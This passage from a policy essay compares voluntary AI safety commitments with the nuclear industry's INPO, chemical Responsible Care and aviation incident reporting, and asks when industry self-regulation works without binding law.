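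American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when they realized that another accident at any plant could ruin all of them. Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs. INPO's teams inspect plants and write up the gaps they find. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as saying the teams are "way more intrusive" than his own agency.

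INPO is formally voluntary, but a utility that ignores it can face financial and regulatory consequences. Utilities must be members to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, and INPO's inspections affect their premiums. King and Lenox report that INPO has also twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of the cases. Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) attributes the system's success to peer pressure, fragile public trust that all the utilities shared, and a constant threat of regulation.

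Financial incentives helped too. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a utility that prevents one protects its profits as well as the public. Regulation also limited competition between utilities, which made it easier for them to share what they had learned.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI commitments, December 2026 |
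|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each company grades itself | Teams that visit the plants | Mostly the companies, with some outside evaluators |
| Penalty for failing | Expulsion, which the association never used | Higher premiums, or a report to the regulator | None under the pledges; fines under some laws |
| Regulator that can stop operations | Not as part of the program | Yes | No US regulator that licenses frontier models |
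| Competition between members | Ordinary | Limited by regulation | Intense |

In 2023 the AI commitments resembled Responsible Care. Laws and embedded evaluators have since moved them somewhat closer to the nuclear model. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, could in principle take on a role like INPO's, but Trout thinks it has "a very long way to go". One obstacle he lists is antitrust law, which helped break up the banks' alliance.

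Newcomers to the nuclear industry are another reason for caution. Of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Technology entrepreneurs started many of the new reactor companies, and a former official told Camacho that newcomers are more likely to see INPO as red tape. AI developers resemble these start-ups more than the old utilities in this respect. The commission also plans fewer inspections. Its chair has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. People can thus use a voluntary program's success to argue for weakening the regulator that helped make it work.

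Aviation is the most encouraging comparison. Pilots and other staff can report mistakes to a confidential database, so airlines learn from incidents that never became accidents. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) recommended a similar system for AI. A study of aviation, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, described a gentle race to the top on safety. AI developers could probably build such a database at little cost, and employees could use it to report problems that their companies would rather not publicize.

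Airlines were also subject to federal safety law from early on. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), industry leaders championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. Regulators tightened those standards considerably after crashes such as the one over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Confidential reporting therefore developed alongside compulsory rules and never had to replace them.

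*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) concludes from aviation and nuclear power that voluntary programs can play an important part in governing frontier AI. It considers industry groups key to better safety in both industries. The evidence fits this conclusion but doesn't support relying on voluntary programs alone, because in both industries a government agency could ground the aircraft or close the plant. The comparison with climate pledges is therefore fairest for AI promises that no regulator backs, and becomes too pessimistic as outside checks and penalties are added.

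### Where optimists and skeptics part

Most optimists about AI commitments do not think promises are enough. Wildeford sees voluntary commitments as a step toward binding rules, and points out that they can gain legal force even before legislators act. When courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what others in its industry do. If most developers test their models for help with biological weapons, a developer that skips these tests and causes harm will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

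SB 53, which built on the developers' own safety frameworks, is better evidence for the stepping-stone view than corporate climate pledges have provided. The Midas Project is more pessimistic about such laws because they let companies write their own promises and check whether they keep them.

Skeptics also doubt that stronger laws will arrive in time. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that governments in many industries required rigorous outside checks only after people had died. US regulators, for example, began approving drugs before sale only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Both camps expect to need binding rules eventually, so they mainly disagree about whether voluntary commitments can prevent a disaster until then, and whether those commitments hasten or delay the rules.

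Confidence in AI safety commitments should fall if the Accord's deadlines pass without auditors and nobody objects, or if Congress overrides the state laws and developers then weaken their frameworks. It should fall further if a company ends its evaluators' access after an unfavorable report. Confidence should rise if evaluators publish an unfavorable report and the company changes its plans because of it, or if the leading developers all support a law that makes their promises compulsory.

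The most informative case would be a model that crosses its developer's published threshold while a rival is weeks behind and nothing has yet gone wrong. If the developer held the model back and let outsiders confirm the reason, its actions would have very little precedent in the record of corporate climate pledges.
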